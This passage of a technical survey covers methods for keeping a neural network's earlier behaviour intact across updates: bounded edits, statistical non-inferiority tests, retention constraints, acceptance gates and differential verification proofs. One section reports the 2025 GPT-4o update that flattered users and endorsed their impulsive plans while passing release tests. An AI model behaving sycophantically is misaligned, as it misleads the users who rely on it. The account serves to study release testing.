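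Selection also becomes harder as modules accumulate. In a sequence of 100 tasks, local module composition reached 63.88% accuracy with 32 modules. The system with stored paths, which was told which task it was facing, reached 68.92% with 142. Versions of local module composition that added more modules did worse, reaching about 61% with 98. A developer can't assume that a selection method tested on six tasks will still work after many more updates.

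### Edits with a radius

A developer who only wants to correct particular mistakes can write down where the new part may act and leave everything else to the old model. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, do this for language models. GRACE leaves all the weights alone and attaches a list of corrections to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. To correct a mistake, the developer takes these steps:

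1. Run the faulty input through the model and store the signal that reaches the chosen layer. This is the key.
2. Train a replacement for the layer's output until the model gives the right answer. This is the value.
3. Set a radius around the key.

For each later input, the software finds the nearest key. If the input's signal is within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the whole model runs as before. An input whose signal is outside every radius is therefore certain to get the old output, apart from any rounding differences.

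The list changes as corrections accumulate, and a new edit can undo part of an earlier one. Suppose the signal is a single number, and the first key is at 0 with a radius of 1. The model then makes a mistake at 1.5. If the right answer there is the same as for the first key, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to include 1.5. If the answer is different, GRACE adds a key at 1.5 and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys. Inputs at 0.9 and −0.9 both used to get the first correction. Now the input at 0.9 gets the second correction, and the one at −0.9 is outside both radii, so it gets the original model's answer again.

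Old correct answers can also become wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a classifier of US Supreme Court documents 381 times, and its accuracy on 914 older documents fell from 99% to 81%, a net loss of about 165 correct answers. No weight had changed, so the newly misclassified documents must have fallen within the radius of some correction. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 52%. Editing a question-answering model 1,000 times lowered its score only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 1.

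A small radius protects unrelated inputs, but a rephrased version of the same question may fall outside it and get the old wrong answer. Increasing the radius covers more rephrasings but also more unrelated inputs. The radius measures distance between internal signals, which may not match differences in meaning. Questions about a drug's dose for adults and for children might produce similar signals, so a correction meant for one could change the answer to the other.

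Like memory slots, an explicit boundary still makes retesting easier, because the developer has to retest only the old inputs that fall within a radius. Deleting the whole list restores the original model.

### Patches on linear regions

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, draw the boundary in the input itself. Their method, REASSURE, works on networks that use the ReLU function. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. REASSURE repairs a mistake as follows:

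1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input.
2. Calculate the smallest linear correction that makes the whole region meet the specification.
3. Build a small support network that outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it.
4. Combine the two into a patch network and add its output to the original network's.

In an example from the paper, two inputs between 0 and 1 produce the output

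$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$$

and the specification requires $y$ to stay between 0 and 2. The network breaks it at $(0.9, 0.9)$, where $y$ is 2.6. In that region both ReLU terms are active, so $y = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which runs from 0 to 3. Subtracting a third of this brings the range down to between 0 and 2. (Fu and Li print a different correction, $-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2$, but it lowers the output at $(0.2, 0.4)$ from 0 to −0.3, which breaks the specification.) With the paper's setting for how quickly the support network falls to 0, the results are:

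| Input | Position | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | Inside the region | 2.60 | 1.73 |
| (0.49, 1) | Just outside | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| (0.45, 1) | Further outside | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The output at $(0.49, 1)$ changes because the correction has to fade out gradually to avoid a sudden jump at the boundary. Fu and Li prove that, if the correction fades quickly enough, every region that doesn't touch the repaired one keeps exactly its old outputs. A neighbouring region's outputs may change, but if they met the specification before, they still do.

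One test of REASSURE used a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The network gave wrong advice in 87 input regions where another aircraft was approaching from the left. REASSURE repaired all of them without breaking any of 79 correct regions for aircraft approaching from the right, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. Another method, which changes the network's own weights, also repaired all 87 but reduced accuracy to 85.6%.

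REASSURE's proof doesn't protect against a wrong specification. If a developer requires the label "cat" throughout a region that also contains some dogs, the repaired network will label those dogs as cats. Describing regions also takes a lot of computation when inputs are large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so for such images Fu and Li attach the patch to a later layer and define the region by that layer's internal signals. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee about which inputs are unaffected, because different images can produce similar signals. After 50 repairs of this kind, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

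REASSURE's proof doesn't cover language models because they contain operations that are not piecewise linear. A developer who edits a language model can still use a boundary like GRACE's, but has to measure how many of the old inputs fall inside it.

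## Statistical tests that a new version has not got worse

Most updates change weights that every task uses, so neither the network's design nor a boundary around the correction protects the old outputs. A developer who has test cases for an earlier task can still run the old and new versions on them and calculate how large a drop in performance might have gone undetected. This usually supports only the claim that average performance has stayed within a tolerance, which is the weakest of the six readings of "unchanged".

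### Non-inferiority

The lack of a significant difference between two versions does not show that the new one is as good, and the fewer questions a test has, the more likely it is to miss a real loss. Suppose the old model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 86, failing eight that the old model got right and getting right four that it failed. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 39% of the time, so a standard significance test finds no evidence of a difference. But at 95% confidence the same results cannot rule out a loss of almost 10 points.

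A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a tolerance, called the margin, and starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that much. The update passes only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. In practice, this means checking that

$$\hat d - e > -m$$

where $\hat d$ is the measured change in the score, $e$ is an allowance for chance and $m$ is the margin. With a margin of 2 points and an allowance of 1, a measured loss of 0.5 points passes, because the true loss is probably no more than 1.5. A measured loss of 1.2 points fails, although the true loss may well be within the margin. A small test now leads to rejected updates, since it needs a large allowance.

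Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, borrow this method from drug trials. They require an update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. For a diagnostic program, the measures might be sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). With a margin of 5 points, an update that raises sensitivity from 80% to 83% may lower specificity from 90% to 87%, but not to 84%.

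People have to choose the margin, the largest acceptable drop in performance, because statistics cannot determine it. In cancer detection, a drop of one percentage point in sensitivity means 100 more missed cancers among every 10,000 patients with cancer, and someone has to decide whether the improvement elsewhere justifies that.

### How many cases a test needs

Hoeffding's bound gives an allowance for chance that holds whatever the model's true score is. If $n$ independent cases each score between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by $e$ or more is at most $\exp(-2ne^2)$. Setting this probability to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

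$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

For one-sided 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.

| Allowance for chance | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (5 points) | 600 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 1,497,866 |

Making the estimate ten times as precise requires a hundred times as many cases. The bound is cautious because it covers the worst possible distribution of scores. For a model that is about 90% accurate, the normal approximation needs about 2,400 cases for an allowance of 0.01. Both calculations require the cases to be independent. Fifteen thousand questions about 100 documents give much less information than one question about each of 15,000 documents. The cases must also come from the kind of use that the claim is about.

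Checking several capabilities takes more data. If the developer tests ten, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one result is misleading could be 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer can divide $\delta$ by ten, which raises the number of cases for each capability from about 15,000 to 26,500.

Showing that a failure is rare can take fewer test cases. If a model passes all of $n$ independent cases, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, though no number of cases can show that the rate is zero. For example, 3,000 cases without a failure put the rate below 0.1%. If one case fails, the same bound requires about 4,700 cases.

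These figures apply to the score of one model. When a developer compares two models on the same cases, each case contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the difference. This range is twice as wide, so Hoeffding's bound requires four times as many cases, or about 60,000 for an allowance of one point. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, reduce this number by using the fact that successive versions usually agree. If the two versions give different answers on at most a share $p$ of cases, a sharper result called Bennett's inequality gives

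$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,h(e/p)}, \qquad h(u) = (1+u)\ln(1+u)-u$$

With an allowance of one point, about 6,200 cases are enough if $p = 0.1$, and about 1,400 if $p = 0.02$. The developer needs correct answers only for the cases where the two versions disagree, about 620 in the first calculation and 28 in the second. Measuring how often they disagree requires no correct answers, although it uses up a little of the permitted error.

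Renggli and colleagues tried this on eight successive versions of a program that recognises emotions in messages. Hoeffding's bound required 44,268 test messages to compare the versions to within two percentage points. However, the 5,509 available messages were enough because no two successive versions disagreed on more than 10% of messages.

### Making each old capability a constraint

A test can reject a bad update but it can't produce a good one. The retention-centric framework of Li and colleagues builds developmental safety (no rise in the loss on any protected task) into the training itself:

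$$\min_w F(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_k(w)-L_k(w_{\text{old}}) \le 0 \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,m$$

Here $F$ is the training loss for the new task, and $L_k$ is the average loss on stored examples of protected task $k$. Ordinary replay minimises a weighted sum of old and new losses, so a large improvement on one task can offset a small decline on another, which the constraints prevent.

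To keep protected tasks from getting worse, the training program adds a penalty proportional to the square of any rise in a protected task's loss. The weight given to repairing each task is then proportional to the rise in its loss. With a penalty strength of 200, a task whose loss has risen by 0.05 gets a weight of 10. A task that has not got worse gets a weight of zero, so training can concentrate on the new task.

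The constraints cover only the stored examples. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the true rise in the loss on every protected task is at most the rise on its stored examples plus

$$\frac{4C}{\sqrt n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of stored examples of the task and $C$ depends on how flexible the model is. (This is the usual case. Their general formula allows the first term to shrink more slowly.) The first term is there because training chose the weights using these same examples, and a flexible model may fit them without keeping the wider ability. With five protected tasks, 4,000 examples of each and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.051, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 106,000 examples per task. The theorem therefore allows a loss of several points in exactly the conditions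 that the researchers tested, even though they describe the goal as strict retention.

The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. Li and colleagues updated CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, to recognise one new condition in pictures taken from cars. They protected the other weather conditions or scene types, except classes with too few images. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy on the new target, followed by how many of the five runs had no loss of accuracy on the test images for any protected class.

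| Target | Accuracy before | 100 examples per protected class | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.6% | 93.6%, 2 runs | 87.2%, 3 runs | 91.1%, 5 runs | 87.2%, 5 runs |
| Fog | 39.5% | 57.2%, 0 runs | 49.3%, 3 runs | 43.3%, 5 runs | 42.8%, 5 runs |
| Overcast | 73.6% | 87.9%, 0 runs | 78.3%, 1 run | 75.6%, 3 runs | 75.3%, 5 runs |

More stored examples gave better retention but usually less improvement. For fog, the gain shrank from 17.7 points to 3.3. Only 43 of the test images show fog, so 3.3 points is between one and two images. The tunnel result is much more convincing because accuracy rose from about 5 of 47 images to 41 with no loss on the protected classes.

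Five successes in five runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that succeeds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of five in a row. "No loss" here refers to the test images, and one protected class, parking lots, had only 49 of them. By Hoeffding's bound, a single accuracy score on 49 images could be 17 points too high.

The comparison with other methods is stronger evidence that constraints help. Several established continual learning methods failed to protect every class in nearly all settings. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, Li and colleagues improved the "dressing room" class while protecting 364 others. When they gave the old classes a single fixed weight, accuracy still fell in more than 30 of them, however large the weight, whereas the constrained method largely preserved them. But the constrained method needs labelled examples of every protected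 task, and a developer who had to delete the old data will not have them.

### Gates that check a finished update

An acceptance gate works with any training method. It takes a finished update, measures its effect on a set of reference inputs called anchors, and then accepts, shrinks or rejects it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built such a gate for LoRA adapters that a developer merges into a language model one after another. The user chooses one of three measures:

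- the fall in the share of anchor questions that the model answers correctly;
- the fall in the model's confidence in its own answers;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs have moved.

If the measure exceeds its limit, the software scales down the adapter's effect, searching for the largest factor between 0.1 and 1 that brings the measure within the limit. If no factor does, it rejects the update. The measure uses each version's confidence in its own answers, so a new version that is confidently wrong would pass.

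Hoy and Celik taught Qwen2.5-7B eight passages, one after another, and repeated this 12 times with different passages. They tried two limits for each measure. The table gives average accuracy on questions about all eight passages.

| Measure and limit | Before the updates | After eight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 7% | 33.5% | 38.5% |
| Correct answers, 10% | 33.7% | 37.8% |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits | 32.2% | 34.9% |
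| Confidence, 0.06 bits | 33.3% | 35.1% |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits | 32.6% | 34.5% |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits | 32.0% | 29.5% |

The paper concludes that gating on correct answers works best, based on a main comparison that uses the better result for each measure. This ranking is uncertain because the scores for individual passages have standard errors of roughly 5 to 10 points. The published tables include no run without a gate, so they don't show how much forgetting the gates prevented. The anchors were passages from earlier updates in the same sequence, so the experiment tested whether the model kept its newly taught facts but didn't test the abilities it had before the updates.

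### Held-out anchors

An October 2026 preprint tries to turn a gate into a certificate. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, keep the anchors out of training and judge the update by its worst effect on any of them. Their gate works as follows:

1. Set aside part of each new batch of data as anchors for later updates, and train the candidate on the rest.
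2. Blend the old and candidate weights in steps of 5%, from entirely old to entirely new.
3. For each blend, calculate the KL divergence from the old model on every stored anchor, and note the largest.
4. Install the blend with the largest share of the candidate whose worst divergence is within a budget $\epsilon$. If no blend passes, keep the old model.

If the old model gives outcome $i$ a probability $p_i$ on an input and the new model gives it $q_i$, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. If the old probabilities of two outcomes are 0.9 and 0.1, a change to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.037, which is within a budget of 0.05. A change to 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.072, which exceeds the budget. The calculation doesn't use correct answers, so the anchors can be unlabelled inputs.

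Using the worst anchor prevents a large change in one anchor from being averaged away. If 999 anchors do not change and one has a divergence of 10, the average is only 0.01. But one corrupted or outdated anchor can then block a useful update.

A model's answer can change even when the divergence is small. In the earlier example, where "cat" and "dog" swapped scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the label changed although the divergence was 0.0008, well within the budget. Ariq and Shahid therefore treat the budget as a limit on change and call for a separate test of performance.

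To say anything about inputs that are not anchors, they need two assumptions. Every protected input must lie within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, as measured in the model's internal representation. The divergence must also change by no more than $L$ for each unit of distance. Any protected input then has an anchor nearby, where the divergence is at most $\epsilon$, and moving from the anchor to the input can add at most $L\rho$. The divergence on every protected input is therefore at most

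$$\epsilon + L\rho$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $L = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the limit is 0.15. If $L$ is 20 instead, the limit is 4.05, which would allow almost any change. Halving the distance $\rho$ can require $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many anchors if inputs vary in ten independent directions. Randomly chosen anchors are also likely to miss rare situations, including dangerous ones, so a developer would have to add anchors for those deliberately.

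Ariq and Shahid tested the gate on recordings from smartphone motion sensors, using a simple classifier that recognises six activities, such as walking. They updated the classifier with data from five groups of people in turn, using at most 1,280 anchors, and repeated the experiment three times.

| Method | Final average accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 93.04% | 1.01 |
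| Replay of old examples | 93.17% | 0.85 |
| Gate with a budget of 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| Gate with a budget of 0.02 | 86.17% | 0.02 |
| Frozen after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |

The gate reduced forgetting by about one point but lowered accuracy by 4.56 points. Further training had improved on the frozen model by 8.62 points, and the gate kept less than half of that gain. On these figures, most developers would prefer replay if they still had the old labels. The gate makes more sense when the labels are gone or when any loss on old behaviour would be very harmful.

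Ariq and Shahid never estimated $L$ or $\rho$, as they acknowledge. The study therefore showed that the installed models stayed within budget on the stored anchors, but not that they did so on other inputs. Estimating $L$ from the steepest change found in a sample would not be enough, since there might be a steeper one outside the sample.

Even if both numbers were available, the guarantee would be weak for long tasks. Ariq and Shahid prove that if the divergence is at most $\kappa$ at every step of an $H$-step task, the average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most $\sqrt{H\kappa/2}$. With $\kappa = 0.05$, this bound is 0.16 for a one-step task and 1, the largest change possible, for a 40-step task.

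This gate's evidence is cleaner than STABLE's because its anchors are kept out of training, and its rule is stricter because it is based on the worst anchor. But STABLE, unlike this gate, has been tried on a language model. Nobody has yet tested both gates on the same candidate updates, so it is unknown which one loses less of the model's earlier capability.

### Using the same test again

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the test results. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tests them all on the same 1,000 questions and installs the one that scores highest. If their errors are independent, that candidate will score about 91.8% on average, by luck alone. With a margin of one point, the inflated score could hide a real loss.

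The problem gets worse when developers adjust each new version in response to the last result. Even a pass or fail result gives developers some information about the test set, and after many attempts the model may fit those particular questions better than the task. Acceptance gates have the same weakness. Ariq and Shahid warn that repeated decisions leak information about anchors, even if the anchors were never used for training.

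Renggli and colleagues calculate how much larger the test set must be to allow for this. If developers do not see the results of $H$ tests, dividing $\delta$ by $H$ is enough. If they learn after each test whether the update passed, there are $2^H$ possible sequences of results, each of which might lead to different later models, so the calculation divides $\delta$ by $2^H$. Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, the cost is lower than it sounds. For one model's score, an allowance of one point and 95% confidence across all the tests, the numbers are:

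| Use of the test set | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One update | 14,979 |
| 32 updates, results hidden from developers | 32,307 |
| 32 updates, pass or fail shown each time | 125,882 |
| 32 updates, each with a new test set | 1,033,824 in total |

The third row applies only if developers learn nothing except whether the model passed or failed. If they see exact scores or read the questions the model got wrong, there are far more possible sequences and the guarantee no longer holds.

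A compromise is to tell developers every result but retire the test set after the first pass. Until then, every result has been a fail, so there is only one possible history and the smaller number in the second row is enough. This suits tests that updates rarely pass. Renggli and colleagues' system alerts developers when a test set has reached its limit, after which they may use the old questions for training. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labelled cases per 32 updates practical for many teams, because two to four people can label that many in a day at two seconds per case. Two seconds may be realistic for sorting photographs, but not for checking medical advice or long computer programs.

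### Small losses that add up

Even a properly run test on fresh data can let a model decline over several updates. If each version may score one point lower than the previous one, a model that began at 90% could fall to 80% after ten updates without failing a test. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

The simulation used a diagnostic program and a margin of 5 points. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every version therefore looked acceptable compared with its predecessor, but two updates in a row made both measures worse. The table gives averages over 50 simulations.

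| Rule for approving an update | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each proposed version only with the latest approved one let sensitivity fall by 7.3 points, more than the margin that was supposed to limit the loss. Comparing with the original version prevented this, but that test fails when the model improves before it gets worse. In another simulation, proposed versions improved from about 70% on both measures, then alternately got worse and better. Comparing them only with the original allowed nearly any version above 70% to be approved, and the final model scored 74.9%. When each proposal was compared with every approved version, the final model scored 79.9%.

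STABLE's experiment shows a similar drift. Under the looser KL limit, each update after the first had to stay within 0.7 bits per token. After eight updates, the model was 1.56 bits from where it had started.

A developer could instead divide the total loss it allows among the updates. If it allows a loss of at most one point over ten updates, each update could lose 0.1 points. But measuring a change that small takes a hundred times as many cases as measuring a change of one point. The developer can avoid needing the extra cases by comparing each new version with a stored reference, and can replace the reference whenever a new version proves to be better. This requires keeping the old models and the software that runs them in working order.

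Chance errors also accumulate. At 95% confidence, a developer who tests 20 updates that are all just bad enough to fail will approve one on average. Feng and colleagues therefore set an error budget for each period. Each test uses part of the budget, and the developer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. They also run each test only on data collected after the developer proposed the model, so the model cannot have been fitted to the test data.

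The stricter rules delay good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a clear improvement, comparing each proposal with all approved versions led to almost the same final model as comparing it with only the latest. But approvals came later, so average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% rather than 77.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that their stricter rules cannot control errors indefinitely without large losses of this kind. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

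All of this assumes that patients and diseases stay much the same. The standard methods for repeated testing control errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, their rules approved bad updates that happened to look good for a while. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), takes up this problem.

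### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations had generally looked good, and responses from the small share of users given the new version suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and went ahead with the update. None of the tests it used to decide whether an update was ready measured sycophancy.

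More test cases would not have helped, because a non-inferiority test on mathematics or programming does not measure whether a model flatters people, even with a million questions. The trial with users may have been misleading, because people tend to like agreement, so the change that did the harm could have raised the model's score.

A gate based on KL divergence might have detected that the answers had changed, but many harmless updates would also trigger it. The developers would still have had to read the changed answers to find out what kind of change it was.

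OpenAI's account also shows why testing each change separately is not enough. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measured results look good.

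## Proving properties of the updated network

When a single failure could be disastrous, as in software that helps pilots avoid collisions, a low measured failure rate may not be enough. A developer may want a proof that covers every input in a stated set. Such a set can be enormous even for tiny images. If each of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit can take any of seven shades of grey, there are more than $10^{660}$ possible pictures.

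A program can prove a property of a network by calculating with whole ranges of numbers instead of single inputs. The developer states the allowed range of each input and a condition that the output must meet, and the program tries to show that no input in those ranges can break the condition. Unlike a test, this needs no labelled examples. But the proof applies to one set of weights, so after an update the developer has to prove the property again or adapt the old proof.

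### Passing ranges through a network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time. Take a network with two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\qquad y=2h_1-h_2$$

Let $x_1$ lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.2.

| Unit | Lowest value | Highest value |
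|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 |
| $y$ | 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 | 2 × 1.3 − 0.5 = 2.1 |

Both hidden ranges are positive, so the ReLUs do not change them. (A range from −1 to 2 would become 0 to 2.) If the specification requires that $y$ never exceed 2.5, this calculation proves that the requirement holds for every input in the set.

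If the limit is 2, the proof fails even though the network meets the limit. With both ReLUs active, $y$ simplifies to $x_1+4x_2$, which never exceeds 1.9. The calculated maximum of 2.1 combines $h_1=1.3$, which requires $x_1=1.1$, with $h_2=0.5$, which requires $x_1=0.9$. Interval bound propagation never leaves out a value the network can reach, but it may include values the network can't reach, so a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false.

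The method's bounds are loosest when it subtracts two nearly equal quantities. If $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the method bounds $h-h$ by −0.2 and 0.2, although the difference is always 0. Comparing an updated network with the old one involves this kind of subtraction, because most of their values are almost the same.

In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) use a small example to show how to tighten the bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs. Suppose the old network computes $2.1x$ and the new one $2x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Subtracting the two output ranges gives −4.1 to 4.1. Subtracting the formulas instead gives $0.1x$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If both networks apply a ReLU, the program can't subtract the formulas directly, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.1x)$ has no single linear formula when $x$ can be positive or negative. Subtracting the output ranges then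 gives −2 to 2.1. The program can tighten this by splitting the inputs at zero. Below zero both outputs are 0, and above zero the linear formulas apply again, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

Splitting takes the most computation because each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such ReLUs could have up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

### Bounding the difference directly

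Paulsen and colleagues tested whether two existing tools could prove that a network and an exact copy of it produce the same outputs. One could not prove it however long it ran, and the other timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

ReluDiff performs differential verification. It requires the two networks to have the same layers, so that every unit in the old network has a counterpart in the new one, and it bounds the difference between each pair. If a connection's weight changes from $w$ to $w'$ and the value it carries changes from $h$ to $h'$, then

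$$w'h'-wh = w'(h'-h)+(w'-w)h$$

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. Suppose $w=2$, $w'=2.1$, $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $h'$ is within 0.01 of $h$. The first term then lies between −0.021 and 0.021 and the second between 0.09 and 0.11, so the total lies between 0.069 and 0.131. Bounding the two networks separately and then subtracting gives −0.331 to 0.531, a range about 14 times as wide. Both terms are zero when the networks are identical, which is why that case was so easy.

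ReLUs also add less imprecision with this approach. The difference between two ReLU outputs always lies between zero and the difference between their inputs, so the range needs at most a small extension to include zero. If the final range is still too wide, ReluDiff splits the input set and repeats the analysis on each part. For one collision-avoidance property, it needed about 66,000 parts, while a tool designed for single networks needed more than 66 million. ReluDiff also rounds its limits outwards at every step, so rounding errors in the proof itself cannot make a range too narrow.

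Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks that give collision-avoidance advice, read handwritten digits or recognise activities from a smartphone's sensors. In each case the "update" was to shorten the weights from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved that the change in the output stayed within a fixed tolerance for 745 of 842 input sets, and no other tool did so for more than 413. The networks had between 300 and 4,096 hidden neurons. ReluDiff already performed poorly on the largest, proving only 22 of 100 cases when every pixel could vary by three grey levels.

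*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) improved how ReLUs that could be on or off are handled. Where ReluDiff replaces a formula with two fixed numbers, NeuroDiff uses upper and lower bounds that still vary with the inputs. It also gives some of the hidden differences their own variables, so that if the same error appears twice with opposite signs in a later layer, it cancels, as in $h-h$. The effect is clear in a small network from the paper. The network has two inputs between −2 and 2, and the update rounds its weights to whole numbers.

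| Method | Proven range of the change in output |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| Pair the units (ReluDiff) | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Add limits that vary with the inputs | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Also name hidden differences (NeuroDiff) | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On many tasks NeuroDiff was more than 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff. The gain mattered most for strict tolerances. The collision-avoidance networks give each action a score between −0.5 and 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 cases, while an upgraded ReluDiff proved 91. On the digit network with 4,096 neurons, NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to six grey levels per pixel, while the upgraded ReluDiff had trouble with changes of four or more.

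All these updates only rounded the weights. Training on a new task can move them much further, and the second term in the formula grows with every change in a weight.

### Which equivalence claims become easier to prove

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff prove that scores stay within a tolerance. Teuber and colleagues explain why the same approach does not speed up proofs that the top label stays the same. Suppose a tool has proved that the lead of "cat" over "dog" falls by at most 0.1. If the old lead was 0.6, the new lead is at least 0.5, so the label stays the same. But a large input set nearly always includes inputs on which the old lead was tiny, such as 0.01, and there the bound can't rule out a change of label. Better arithmetic can't solve this, because the proof must cover even inputs on which the old network had no lead.

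They therefore propose a weaker claim, which is that the new network must give the same label wherever the old one had a confidence of at least $\delta$. Confidence here is the probability that the network assigns to its top label, calculated from the scores with the softmax function. A confidence of $\delta$ or more means that the top score leads every other score by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

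A label given with 90% confidence has a lead of at least 2.20, and one given with 99% confidence has a lead of at least 4.60. If a tool proves that the update cannot reduce any lead by more than 2, every label that the old network gave with at least 90% confidence will stay the same.

Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff and ran it with and without differential reasoning on each kind of claim.

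| Claim about the new network | Does tracking the difference help? |
|---|---|
| Every score stays within a tolerance | Yes, with about 15 times as many proofs on one set of digit networks |
| The top label stays the same | No, the proofs took longer |
| The top label stays the same where the old network was confident | Yes, up to 677 times faster with a 99% threshold |

VeryDiff also proved more often than NeuroDiff that scores stay within a tolerance, in 169 collision-avoidance cases to NeuroDiff's 121 and 457 digit cases to 410. The test of the confidence-based claim used networks that classify particle jets at CERN, the physics laboratory. The updates removed some weights and trained the networks further, which is closer to a real update than rounding. VeryDiff completed 77 proofs, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose tool. But α,β-CROWN found more inputs that break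 a claim, with 110 to VeryDiff's 62 on one set of digit networks, so a developer who doesn't know whether an update is safe would do well to run both.

The result is less useful when the confidence threshold is high, because it then covers fewer inputs. For three of the networks, neither tool could prove anything below a confidence of 99.99999%, and few inputs may reach that. The claim also relies on the old network's confidence being well founded, because if the old network was confidently wrong about an input, the property requires the new one to make the same mistake. Teuber and colleagues add that the speed advantage may shrink as the two sets of weights move apart.

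### Reusing the cases of an old proof

Often a developer only needs the new network to keep a property already proved for the old one, even if the two networks' outputs differ. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called IVAN, which stores how the old proof divided the problem into cases. This saves part of the work of running the verifier again from scratch.

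Their verifier first tries to bound the output for the whole input set. If the bound is too loose, it chooses a ReLU and considers two cases, one where the ReLU is on and one where it is off. It goes on splitting until it can settle every case, which leaves a tree of decisions. In the paper's example, a network with four ReLUs needs four splits. The verifier calculates nine bounds, four for cases that it then has to split and five for the final ones. For an updated version of the network, the work is as follows:

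| Approach to the updated network | Bounds to calculate |
|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 9 |
| Go straight to the old proof's five final cases | 5 |
| First remove a split that had helped little | 3 |

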